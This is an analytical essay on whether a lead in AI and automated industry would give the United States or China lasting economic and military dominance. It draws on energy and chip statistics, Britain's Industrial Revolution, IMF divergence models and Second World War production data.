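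American power plant construction is speeding up. *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), from the government's energy statistics agency, EIA, reports that developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026. PJM's 30 GW of data center growth is about 5 GW a year, a small fraction of that. The American problem is getting dependable power to particular places soon enough, since a solar farm in Texas cannot run a data center in Virginia. Demand is also growing again after a long flat period, though National Law Review's *The Grid's First-Half 2026 Fuel Mix* puts the increase in the first half of 2026 at only about 1 percent.

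China is limited by its supply of chips. Its data centers used 9.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in October 2026, 37 percent more than a year earlier, according to official figures in *Yapay zeka ve elektrikli araçlar Çin’in elektrik tüketimini artırdı*, an article in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist. That was just over 1 percent of the country's electricity, or about 119 TWh at a yearly rate. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, and their use has grown since. The Chinese statistics may leave out some company data centers. But China uses about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, so it could power far more chips than it has.

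The year's growth in Chinese data center use required an extra 3.6 GW of continuous power, a tiny part of the generating capacity China built. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI systems it had identified, and China about 15 percent. Epoch's list covered only a fraction of the world's systems, and Chinese owners have reason to hide theirs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. American export controls are one cause of the gap.

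Money is the other American advantage. The private investment figures in the table come from the Council of Economic Advisers, which also estimates that China's public spending on AI was about $56 billion in 2025. Adding this to China's private investment would cut the American lead from twelvefold to less than twofold, if figures from two different years can be combined. But the American figure counts outside investment in AI companies, and leaves out the much larger sums that Google, Microsoft and others spend on their own data centers.

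Both countries depend on materials they cannot easily replace. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips and power equipment. The Council cites a forecast that by 2030 data centers could need more than 10 percent of today's world supply.

### Two theories of what to build

China's policy emphasizes using AI more than having the best model. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The plan calls for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to have AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030.

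Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* interprets China's approach as a ten-year strategy. China would work on catching up in chips and meanwhile accept models one or two years behind America's. It would try to win by putting its weaker AI into robots, drones and weapons while the better American models answered questions in data centers. This is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits China's weaknesses and strengths.

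The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI across factories, ports and power grids. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics figures in the table, which lends some support to that claim. However, most of these robots are mechanical arms that repeat a programmed movement, so they show a lead in automation but not necessarily in AI.

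The United States has looked abroad for places to build. The Council describes a plan for OpenAI, Nvidia and other American companies to build data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia has set up its own AI company, Humain, with a $10 billion venture fund. Gulf states have cheap energy, money to invest and governments that can approve a site quickly. It is better for Washington if they build with American chips than with Chinese ones. Some, such as Qatar, belong to Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains.

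A data center in Abu Dhabi adds to American power only if Americans control it. The host owns the land and the electricity, and in a dispute could cut off the power or seize the building. But the chips inside would soon be out of date, and the host would need American permission to replace them. This gives the United States some leverage as long as no other supplier can match its chips. The power stations would stay useful to the host for decades, whoever supplied the chips.

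### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial phase

In the January 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance, and why these countries might have a structural advantage. One possible reason is that a government that controls the grid, the land and the courts can overrule objections like those that delayed PJM.

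If factories that build factories double in number every year, then to catch up, a country that starts a year after its rival must begin with twice as much useful industry as the rival did. Each further year of delay doubles that amount.

China's starting advantage depends on what counts as useful industry. Its manufacturing output is about 1.7 times that of the United States by value, enough to make up for a delay of about nine months. It installs 8.6 times as many industrial robots, enough to make up for about three years. Manufacturing output includes clothes and processed food, which don't help build factories, and robot installations measure only one kind of machine. China's actual advantage is probably between the two estimates.

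Japan, South Korea and Germany, all American allies, together installed about 102,000 robots in 2024. If their industry were fully available to the United States, China's lead in robots would shrink to just over a year. But the allies would have to fill American orders first, even when their own industries wanted the same machines.

Lowy Institute commentary argues that if American laboratories achieved superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably be able to follow closely. DeepSeek took about four months to match a model OpenAI had announced, and *Astral Codex Ten* puts the gap China is willing to accept at one to two years. On these figures China could plausibly catch up with and pass a leader that reached AGI first, assuming factories double about once a year. If they doubled every three months, even an 8.6-fold advantage would make up for only a nine-month lag.

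The calculation also assumes that both countries' factories grow equally fast once they start, but the leader's better AI might design and manage them better. If the leader's factories doubled every nine months and the follower's every twelve, the ratio of the leader's factories to the follower's would double every three years. Even if the follower started with a large advantage, the leader would eventually overtake it. China would benefit in the same way if its experience of building at scale made its factories grow faster.

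China's shortage of chips is a more immediate difficulty. A country could have enough factories to begin an industrial explosion but too few chips to run the robots and AI engineers it needs. Binder accepts that his estimate might not account for a bottleneck like this. China would need either its own chip industry or AI that runs on much less computing power. If the shortage lasts ten years, as it could under the strategy described by *Astral Codex Ten*, China's factories may not make up for it.

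Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that a party that controls markets, banks and universities can mobilize resources for a single achievement, but that an industrial revolution needs one disruptive innovation after another. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik and still fell behind. This political objection matters most in the later stages of an industrial explosion, when growth depends on new technology. China's solar industry also doesn't fit the Soviet comparison well, because Chinese firms kept cutting costs while competing with one another.

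A RAND paper on long-term AI competition argues that the country that wins the initial race could be badly harmed by AI accidents or disruption, while countries that adopt AI later and manage its risks better end up ahead. The paper considers this plausible if the early damage is serious but not catastrophic.

By November 2026, Forethought researchers Davidson and Avi Parrack were discussing whether a lead in space could compensate the United States if China pulled ahead on Earth. In an episode published in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, they suggest that SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. This might secure the best orbits early. But a space industry would at first depend on machines made on Earth, and in this scenario China would be making more of them.

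### Does building first give a lasting lead?

Two countries can both build data centers, and the one that starts later gets better chips for its money. Suppose they spend the same amount each year, but the leader starts two years earlier. The price of computing halves every two years, as Hanson assumed, while the cost of a power plant stays the same. If nothing wears out, the leader's advantage changes as follows:

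| Years since the leader started | Ratio of computing power | Ratio of power plants |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.25 |

After ten years the leader has only 3 percent more computing power, because both countries bought most of their chips recently. If chips last five years, the lead disappears in year seven, when the leader scraps the last of the chips it bought before its rival started. Power plants and grid connections keep their value much longer, so a surplus of them is a more durable advantage than a surplus of chips. China's electricity surplus may therefore outlast America's computing surplus.

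The leader can keep its advantage if it earns money from its early chips and spends that money on more chips, which is the hardware loop in Sytsma's model. It would then be outspending its rival instead of matching it, and the ratio would stay at 1.5 from year four on only if its spending stayed about 50 percent higher. So far it is unclear whether the spending pays for itself.

A head start in factories that build factories does not fade in this way. If both countries' industries keep doubling at the same rate, the leader's stays the same number of times larger. Neither country has that kind of industry yet, and a leader in chips would have to use its temporary advantage to build automated factories before its rival caught up. It would have only a few years, and new American power plants may spend much of that time waiting for a grid connection.

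## What did the Industrial Revolution do to the balance of power?

Britain's industrialization is the closest precedent for a country pulling ahead of others through growth. From the late eighteenth century, British firms learned to make cloth and iron with machines driven by coal. Output grew slowly by modern standards. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that it rose by less than 1 percent a year in the 1760s and 1770s, and just under 2 percent in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Part of that growth came from a rising population. Income per person in most of the world hardly grew at all, so even slow growth opened a large gap over a century. Historians call the gap between Western Europe and Asia the Great Divergence.

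### How far Britain pulled ahead

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's percentage share of world manufacturing, including goods made by hand. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these figures:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
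| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Britain's share of total world output rose much less than its share of manufacturing, because farming and services still made up most of the world economy. According to the economist Angus Maddison, Britain produced about 5 percent of world GDP in 1820, 9 percent in 1870 and 8 percent in 1913. Over the same period, China's share fell from about 33 percent to 9 percent, and India's from 16 percent to 8 percent.

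China's share of world manufacturing fell mainly because other countries' output grew. Bairoch's totals imply that Chinese manufacturing shrank by about a third during the nineteenth century while the world's grew nearly fourfold. If Chinese output had stayed level, China's share would still have dropped from 33 percent to about 9.

The early figures are rough. Nobody recorded how much cloth Chinese or Indian families wove in 1750, so Bairoch had to make assumptions about what people consumed. Maddison assumed that Chinese income per person stayed the same for centuries before 1820. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Li later estimated that it had been falling, which would mean that China was already well behind Britain when the factories arrived. The direction of change after 1800 is much more certain than the size of the initial gap.

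Bairoch also estimated industrial output per person. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reprints his index, with a warning that the data are "far from perfect". Dividing Britain's figure by each of the others shows how its lead changed:

| Britain's output per person as a multiple of | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
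| The United States' | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| China's | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 16 | 22 | 33 | 38 |

Until 1860, Britain was pulling ahead of both Germany and China. After that, its lead over Germany shrank while its lead over China kept growing, even though both countries faced the same leader with the same technology.

In 1860, German industry produced as much per person as British industry had in the early 1790s, so Germany was nearly 70 years behind. By 1913 it was about 35 years behind. At the growth rates of the time, the lead of nearly 70 years gave Britain only about four times Germany's industrial output per person. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would give the same ratio.

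### Why the lead lasted against some countries

Different explanations of Britain's early start imply different things about how long such a start should last. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argued that the richest parts of China were about as developed as England until late in the eighteenth century. In his account, Britain, unlike the Yangzi delta, had coal close to its workshops and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas instead of growing them on its own land. To replace its American cotton with wool in 1830, Britain would have needed about 23 million acres of pasture, more than all its farmland.

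If Pomeranz is right, a lead based on coal should fade once other countries with coal learn to use it, as Germany and the United States did. Colonies are harder for latecomers to acquire, because the best ones are already taken. An AI lead that rests on chips or electricity would be more like the lead based on coal, since a rival can eventually produce its own.

Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) argues that industrialization began in Britain because of prices. British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labor paid for itself in Britain when it would have lost money in France or India. Early steam engines used about 45 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, which made sense only beside a coal mine. British engineers kept improving them, and by the late nineteenth century the best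 engines needed about two pounds, which made them worth buying almost anywhere and removed the reason industry had been confined to Britain.

Low wages still held the poorest countries back, because a cotton mill that replaced ten workers saved an Indian owner much less money than an English owner. Allen's account therefore fits both rows of the table, since German wages were close enough to British ones to make improved machines profitable, while Chinese and Indian wages were too low.

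A third group of economists, including Douglass North and Daron Acemoglu, gives more weight to institutions. They argue that people invest when the law protects their property and limits what rulers can take. A lead based on institutions should last as long as other countries keep their old ones, which can be a very long time. But Germany under Bismarck and Japan after 1868 industrialized quickly without copying the British constitution, so the necessary reforms seem to have been narrower than replacing a whole political system.

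Countries that failed to industrialize early trailed the leaders for more than a century. The economist Bénétrix and his coauthors found that manufacturing in poorer countries grew fastest between 1950 and 1973. Less industrialized countries, as a group, tended to grow faster than the leaders only between 1920 and 1990.

### From factories to conquest

Europeans and the settler countries they had founded controlled about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and about 84 percent by 1914. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Daniel Headrick attributes much of this expansion to a few inventions.

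Steamships let European navies fight far inland. Britain fought the First Opium War of 1839–42 to force China to accept its trade, including its opium. Its iron steamer *Nemesis* towed warships and attacked forts in rivers too shallow for larger vessels. In 1842 a British fleet went up the Yangzi and took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, crossed the river. Within weeks China agreed to give up Hong Kong, open five ports and pay an indemnity. British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860, at the end of the Second Opium War.

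Disease had kept Europeans out of most of Africa. Between 1817 and 1836, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year. The drug quinine made survival much more likely. In 1854, a British expedition whose members took it daily went up the Niger without losing a European to fever. Rear-loading rifles, and later machine guns, then made battles extremely one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 11,000 men and lost about 50.

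The First Opium War shows that the bigger economy doesn't always win. When it began, China still produced more manufactured goods than Britain, and its total output was several times larger. Britain won because it could put a few thousand men with better ships and guns at a decisive point. So a high GDP isn't enough for dominance. Much of the leader's growth has to come from better technology, and some of that technology has to be useful in war.

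Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), argues that the military lead came before the factories. His explanation is a contest between two rulers for a prize worth P. Each decides how much military effort to make, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. If a unit of effort costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂, their combined effort is

Z = P / (c₁ + c₂)

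Before subtracting the fixed cost of having an army, the first ruler can expect to gain P × (c₂ / (c₁ + c₂))², where P is the prize and c₁ and c₂ are his and his rival's costs. Suppose the prize is 100 and the fixed cost is 10. Two rulers with equal costs each expect 25, so both arm and fight. A ruler whose costs are four times his rival's expects only 4, so he stays out. With no war, neither spends much, and weapons stop improving.

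Hoffman argues that Europe's rulers were closely matched, fought constantly and used gunpowder heavily, so they learned something about guns and ships from each war. The emperors of China had no equally strong rival nearby and often faced nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of little use.

Britain began conquering India before there was much of an industrial gap between them. On Bairoch's index, industrial output per person in 1750 was 7 in India and 10 in Britain. The East India Company won control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and defeated the Marathas, its last great Indian rival, in 1818, using muskets, Indian soldiers and Indian taxes. The conquest may have helped to cause the later gap, because it gave Britain control of India's trade policy.

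Headrick is more convincing about China's rivers and the interior of Africa, which Europeans with sailing ships and muskets had largely failed to enter. The two accounts fit together if industry extended a military lead Europe already had. That would weaken the precedent for the growth view, since no country in the nineteenth century went from military equality to dominance through industrial growth alone.

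An industrial gap did not always lead to conquest. Countries that were behind could buy weapons and machinery from those ahead. Ethiopia bought modern rifles in large numbers before it destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan, which had to open its ports to American warships in the 1850s, bought ships and machinery, hired foreign engineers and defeated Russia in 1905.

### Why Britain never dominated Europe

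At its peak, Britain's industrial output per person was four times Germany's, but it still could not dictate to its neighbors. It needed France's help to defeat Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56. In 1864 the British government wanted to protect Denmark from Prussia and Austria, but backed down when it could find no ally. Britain then stood by as Prussia united Germany, which would become its main rival.

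Britain's industrial lead didn't let it dominate Europe, partly because the rest of Europe together made about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1860, against Britain's fifth. Other European states also had large armies, long experience of war and arms makers who quickly adopted new methods, so a fourfold lead in manufacturing over a state like Prussia didn't make that state's army obsolete.

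Britain tried to keep its technology at home. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Neither law worked well, partly because customs officers could search ships for machine parts but couldn't detect what emigrants had memorized. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton-spinning machines as an apprentice, sailed to America in 1789 and built them from memory in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, set up as a machine maker in what is now Belgium, which became the most industrialized country on the continent. The bans may have delayed some copying, though nobody knows by how much.

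After 1843 Britain sold its machines freely and lent its savings abroad. By 1913 British investors owned roughly £4 billion of foreign assets, including many American railroads. They earned good returns by helping the United States as it overtook Britain. Private profit easily outweighed national advantage in Britain's case, and Davidson worries about the same conflict when American companies sell AI abroad.

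The United States passed Britain in total manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and Germany did so by 1913. Bairoch puts Germany's share of world manufacturing in 1913 at 14.8 percent and Britain's at 13.6. Germany was ahead because its population was about one and a half times Britain's; British industry still produced about a third more per person. The United States led both countries in total and per person.

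Ding uses the American case to support his theory that the gains from new technology go to the country that adopts it most widely. After 1870, the United States became the most productive economy, even though Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes and was strong in electrical equipment. If nations rose by dominating a few new industries, Germany should have come out on top. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from American gun factories to sewing machines, bicycles, farm equipment and eventually cars. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and the profession agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so a method developed in one industry worked in others.

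He applies the same idea to Britain's rise. British firms had access to many mechanics who could adapt iron machinery to whatever a workshop made, while France had excellent scientists but fewer such mechanics. Because such effects take decades, he argues, electricity came too late to explain America's lead by 1914.

Ding's book addresses how the technology of the time could have made Britain the leader in productivity, if technology was the cause. He said on a podcast from the Brussels research institute ECIPE (2025) that the book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power.

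The American case also has a simpler explanation. The United States had cheap land, coal, iron ore and the largest internal market in the industrial world, and its population grew from about 5 million in 1800 to 97 million in 1913. These advantages would have helped it even if its engineers had been no better at spreading methods between industries. With only three industrial revolutions to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of these advantages from the effect of spreading methods.

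Ding's theory is still useful for judging the growth view because it describes rivals that all had access to the same technology. In those conditions, a lead lasted a few decades and then passed to a larger country that adopted the technology more widely. The growth view holds only if the leader keeps AI to itself, or growth is so fast that delaying rivals by a few years is enough for dominance, or both.

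### A second Great Divergence?

In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI might cause a second Great Divergence. The Council notes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the past 25 years, so a new divergence would reverse that trend. It compares countries only on what economists can measure now, leaves AGI aside, and does not forecast how wide a gap might become.

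That choice leaves out the case in which the comparison matters most. If AI raised American GDP by 45 percent over ten years, the highest estimate the Council lists for that period, and no other country gained anything, the American share of world output would rise from about 25 percent to 33 percent. That would be a big change, but much smaller than China's decline in the nineteenth century.

The Council's own data look more like the nineteenth-century pattern than its headline suggests, with the leader's strongest rivals close behind it and the poorest countries hardly taking part, much as in 1900. Private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the European Union. Yet seven countries have models among the world's best 200, and the last of the seven, Israel, is only 11 months behind the American frontier. Middle-income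 countries accounted for about half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent.

The administration wants to achieve dominance partly by exporting American AI. Exports would earn money and tie customers to American suppliers. They would also spread the technology, as British machine exports did after 1843.

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), modeled how AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. They treat AI as a kind of capital called "robots" that substitutes for workers, and give both countries the same technology except that the rich one is more productive overall. Firms buy robots until the last one costs as much as the labor it saves, which leads to this equation:

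(robots per worker in the rich country) / (robots per worker in the poor country) = (rich wage / poor wage)^σ

Here σ measures how easily robots replace people. If wages are ten times as high in the rich country, it has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and 1,000 times as many when σ is 3. When robots improve, the country that already uses them heavily gains far more. This formalizes Allen's argument about British wages.

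Alonso and colleagues model a rich country 15 times as well off as a poor one, roughly the gap between the United States and low-income countries, and then double the productivity of robots. With σ at 3, income per person eventually rises by about 39 percent in the rich country and by much less in the poor one. The poor country can also become poorer for a time, because its savers send their money abroad to pay for robots in the rich country. In a version with two goods, and robots that replace only unskilled workers, the poor country can end up permanently poorer because the price of what it sells falls.

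In the model, savings flow to the country that is already ahead, because returns are highest there. Before 1913, savings flowed the other way, as British investors financed railroads in younger economies, where land was plentiful, machines were few and returns were high.

Even so, the divergence in the model is small. If the poor country gained nothing, a 39 percent rise would widen the gap from 15 times to about 21. Alonso, Berg and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the version published in an economics journal, *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (2022). The Council cites a long-run American gain of 4.7 to 19.5 percent from that version.

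Doubling robot productivity once is a modest experiment. If it kept doubling, robots would eventually do nearly all the work, and under the model's equations output would then depend only on capital and robots. The return on both would stay higher in the rich country as long as its overall productivity stayed higher, and in the basic version of the model it is about five times the poor country's. If money could move freely, nearly all new investment would go to the rich country, giving it a runaway lead. This depends on the productivity gap surviving full automation, and nobody knows whether it would. If the gap comes from scarce skills, AI workers could supply them anywhere, but if it comes from bad courts, unreliable electricity or corrupt officials, these would hurt a factory full of robots too.

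*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), another IMF working paper, uses a model with many countries and industries and also finds that AI will widen income gaps in favor of advanced economies. The effect depends on how exposed a country's industries are to AI, how well prepared the country is to use it, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Cerutti and colleagues expect low-income countries to gain less even if their preparation and access improve.

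These models compare rich countries with poor ones, so they are of little use for understanding a contest between the United States and China. Alonso and colleagues report that middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5 percent in 2010 to almost 24 percent in 2016, mostly because of China. Under their equation, China should have far fewer robots per worker than the United States because its wages are much lower. But in 2024 China installed more than eight times as many industrial robots as the United States, more than its larger factory workforce can account for.

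## Does the side that produces more win the war?

Binder expects a country with automated industry to make more weapons of all types than its rivals, without hiring anyone to build them. If the side with more weapons usually wins, a growth lead would let a country defeat others without inventing anything new. The Second World War is the strongest evidence that the side with more weapons usually wins, although the bigger producers were losing in its first years.

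### What the Allies and the Axis made

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares the GDP of the great powers on each side. In 1938 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union together produced 2.4 times as much as Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan. The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941, because Germany had taken over the French economy, and rose to 3.1 in 1944.

The Allies' advantage in weapons was larger. The table gives Harrison's production figures for 1942 to 1944, with each country's GDP in 1943 in billions of 1990 dollars:

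| | GDP | Combat aircraft | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Major warships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,399 | 153,100 | 86,000 | 6,755 |
| Britain | 361 | 61,600 | 20,700 | 651 |
| Soviet Union | 305 | 84,800 | 77,500 | 55 |
| Germany | 426 | 65,000 | 35,200 | 703 |
| Japan | 194 | 40,700 | 2,400 | 438 |
| Italy | 137 | 8,900 | 2,000 | 218 |

The three Allies made 2.6 times as many aircraft as the Axis, 4.7 times as many tanks and 5.5 times as many warships. The warship figures are the least reliable guide to strength, because a submarine counts the same as an aircraft carrier and Germany's total consists only of submarines.

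Harrison concludes that economics decided the outcome of the war, but only in its second half. Until early 1942, Germany and Japan beat richer opponents through surprise, speed and skill. Their conquests also narrowed the Allies' economic lead. Measured by the prewar output of the territory each side controlled in 1942, the Allies were ahead by only 1.3 to 1. Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. Harrison attributes the Axis failure to win quickly mainly to military mistakes, so the Allies' larger economies mattered only because Allied armies had survived long enough to benefit from them.

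### More tanks from a smaller economy

Between 1942 and 1944 the Soviet economy was about three quarters the size of Germany's, yet it produced 2.2 times as many tanks and 1.3 times as many combat aircraft. Germany also spent a larger share of its national income on the war, about 70 percent in 1943 compared with about 61 percent for the Soviet Union, which implies that Germany spent roughly 60 percent more in total.

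Part of the explanation is that the Soviet Union had prepared for a long time. According to Harrison's chapter in *The Economics of the Second World War*, the number of Soviet defense plants and research centers doubled between 1917 and 1928, again by 1935 and again by 1940. In 1939 the country already made 42 percent more tanks than Germany and 2.6 times as many guns. The Soviet Union also built a few standard designs in huge numbers, while German industry relied on skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product. The historian Richard Overy counted more than 400 models and variants of German aircraft in production at one point.

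The two countries also spent their weapons budgets differently. In mid-1944, Germany spent about 65 percent on aircraft and ships, while the Soviet Union spent 33 percent. Some of the Soviet lead in tanks therefore came from Germany's decision to build fighters and submarines. The production figures leave out American aid, which let Soviet factories concentrate on weapons.

A poor country that tries to mobilize its economy for war usually fails. Harrison points out that China had a larger economy than Japan in 1938, but that its economy fell apart under attack, as Russia's had in the First World War. Farmers with little to buy stopped selling food to the towns. The Soviet government avoided this by controlling the harvest, though the peasants suffered terribly. Rich countries could mobilize more easily, and Britain did so even though it imported much of its food and fuel.

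### How long it takes to convert

The United States spent 2 percent of its national income on the military in 1940, 11 percent in 1941, 31 percent in 1942 and 42 percent in 1943. So the world's largest economy needed about three years to reach full production, and it had two oceans between its factories and its enemies. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944.

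Once conversion was under way, weapons output grew very fast. American factories made 2,141 combat aircraft in 1939 and about 74,000 in 1944, doubling production about once a year. GDP rose by only 72 percent over the same period. Conversion alone made aircraft output grow at the rate Binder expects from a fully automated economy.

This matters for the growth view because a follower could do the same. A country that raised its military spending from 2 to 42 percent of its income would have 21 times as much to spend on weapons, even if its economy did not grow. A leader that kept spending 2 percent while its economy doubled every year would need more than four years to match that increase. But the follower could do this only once, and its people would have to accept much lower consumption.

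### Did production decide it?

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that the balance of power follows economic strength, and that the side with the stronger productive base usually wins long wars between great powers. He also warned that heavy military spending can weaken the economy that pays for it. The leader in a growth race would face this problem, because factories used to make missiles can't also be used to expand production.

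*Why the Allies Won* (Overy, 1995) argues that superior resources did not make victory inevitable. The Allies still had to learn to fight, as the Soviet army did after its disasters of 1941. They also had to organize production, keep their coalition together and persuade their people to go on. Harrison's account of the first half of the war supports him. But Overy's argument is harder to apply to the second half, because the Allies' greater resources also let them survive defeats that would have forced a smaller power out of the war, which gave them time to learn.

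The historian Phillips O'Brien accepts that production mattered but thinks historians have looked for its effects in the wrong place. In his chapter of *The Economics of the Second World War*, he reports that the German army received only about a third of German munitions. In July 1944, tanks made up about 8 percent of munitions and aircraft 48 percent. He argues that Allied aircraft and ships won the war by destroying Axis weapons before they reached a battlefield. The Allies cut off raw materials, bombed factories and left the Axis too short of fuel to train its pilots properly, so many crashed on the way to the front. According to his book *How the War was Won*, the Allies destroyed more than half of Axis equipment this way.

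Germany could replace the tanks it lost at Kursk, the great battle of July 1943, within weeks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, it lost about 350 armored vehicles in the ten worst days and built more than 12,000 that year, so the loss was about 3 percent of annual production. O'Brien's figure of 0.2 percent of a year's output is too low for tanks alone, but it is roughly right for all munitions, of which tanks were about 8 percent.

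Germany could not replace the men so easily. In *World War II* (2015), a review of the book, Harrison argued that O'Brien undervalues soldiers, morale and territory. Germany lost 800,000 men at Stalingrad, by Harrison's earlier count, and aircraft need land to fly from. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, the war in the air and at sea would have become much harder for the other Allies. Harrison concludes that no single front was decisive, because each country spread its effort until more of any one weapon would have helped about as much as more of another.

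O'Brien's account is mostly a warning for a country growing very fast, because an industrial explosion would need a continuous flow of ore, fuel and machinery that an enemy could cut off. Japan made about as much steel as the Soviet Union in 1942 and 1943, but American submarines and aircraft then cut off its imports. Harrison (2023) concludes that attacks on an enemy's economy work in wars of attrition, in combination with fighting. However, the leader could recover unusually quickly. If its capacity doubled every year, it could rebuild from the loss of half its factories in about a year, provided the attacks stopped and spared the suppliers it depended on.

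### What the statistics show

Studies of many conflicts give a less clear answer than the Second World War does. The political scientist Michael Beckley examined 381 battles fought since 1900. According to a summary in Wilson Quarterly (2010), measures such as defense budgets and numbers of soldiers predicted the winner no better than a coin toss. The best single predictor was income per person. A growth leader would have a very high income per person but might not gain the same advantage from it. In the past, rich countries usually had educated soldiers, good maintenance and competent officials. Income from robots could rise without improving any of these.

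Rich countries may also win for reasons other than money, such as good government. Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025), in *Who Wins Wars?*, tried to isolate the effect of money by using changes in world commodity prices, which make some countries suddenly richer than their opponents through no decision of their own. They studied 742 disputes between pairs of countries from 1977 to 2013. A windfall worth 10 percent of GDP, relative to the opponent, raised a country's chance of winning rather than drawing by 3.2 percentage points. Only about a tenth of such windfalls went to the military, so if money helps only through military spending, an extra 10 percent of GDP spent on the armed forces would raise the chance of winning by about 32 points.

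One example is Libya, which fought Chad twice. During the first conflict, high oil prices brought Libya gains larger than its annual GDP, and it won. Oil prices then collapsed, Libya could not pay for Soviet weapons, and in 1987 it lost to Chadian soldiers in Toyota pickup trucks. But Libya was much richer than Chad both times, and Chad had French help, so the size of Libya's economy alone could not have predicted both results.

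The estimate is stronger evidence that money helps in disputes than that it decides major wars. Only about ten of the disputes, or 1.4 percent, were full wars. Most involved limited attacks, shows of force or threats, in which a government may give way because the stakes are low.

### How armies fight

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted earlier explanations of victory into three groups. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) lists them as greater numbers, better technology and "force employment", meaning how an army uses what it has. Biddle argued for the third. Since about 1918, he wrote, modern firepower has destroyed any force that stays exposed, so armies survive by dispersing, hiding, using cover and defending in depth with reserves behind the front. Superior weapons do much less damage to armies that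 master these methods.

One of his cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944. After an enormous bombardment, British forces attacked a few hundred German tanks near Caen with about 1,100 of their own. The British advanced about seven miles but lost several hundred tanks and failed to break through, because the Germans had arranged their defenses in depth. In the Gulf War of 1991, by contrast, Iraqi troops dug in badly, and American tanks destroyed them with few losses.

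Biddle's argument casts more doubt on the value of production in a single battle than in a long war. Germany defended well at Goodwood, but unlike the Allies, it could not replace its losses, and its front in Normandy collapsed within weeks. His evidence also comes from human armies, which need years of training. If drones did most of the fighting, a country could copy the skill of its best unit to every machine, and the side with better AI might gain in both numbers and skill.

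### When the richer side stops

The United States dropped more than three times as many tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia as it dropped in the Second World War. It withdrew its troops in 1973, and North Vietnam took the South in 1975. In Afghanistan, the United States spent about $2 trillion over twenty years, in a country whose yearly GDP was about $20 billion, and the Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021.

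*On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (2023), a model of attrition applied to the Pacific War, distinguishes military endings, in which one side can no longer fight, from political endings, in which one side quits. The wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan ended politically. The United States spent about 9 percent of GDP on defense at the height of the Vietnam War, far below the 42 percent it spent in 1943, because it had much less at stake than its enemy. North Vietnam got most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and China, whose factories American bombers could not attack without starting a larger war.

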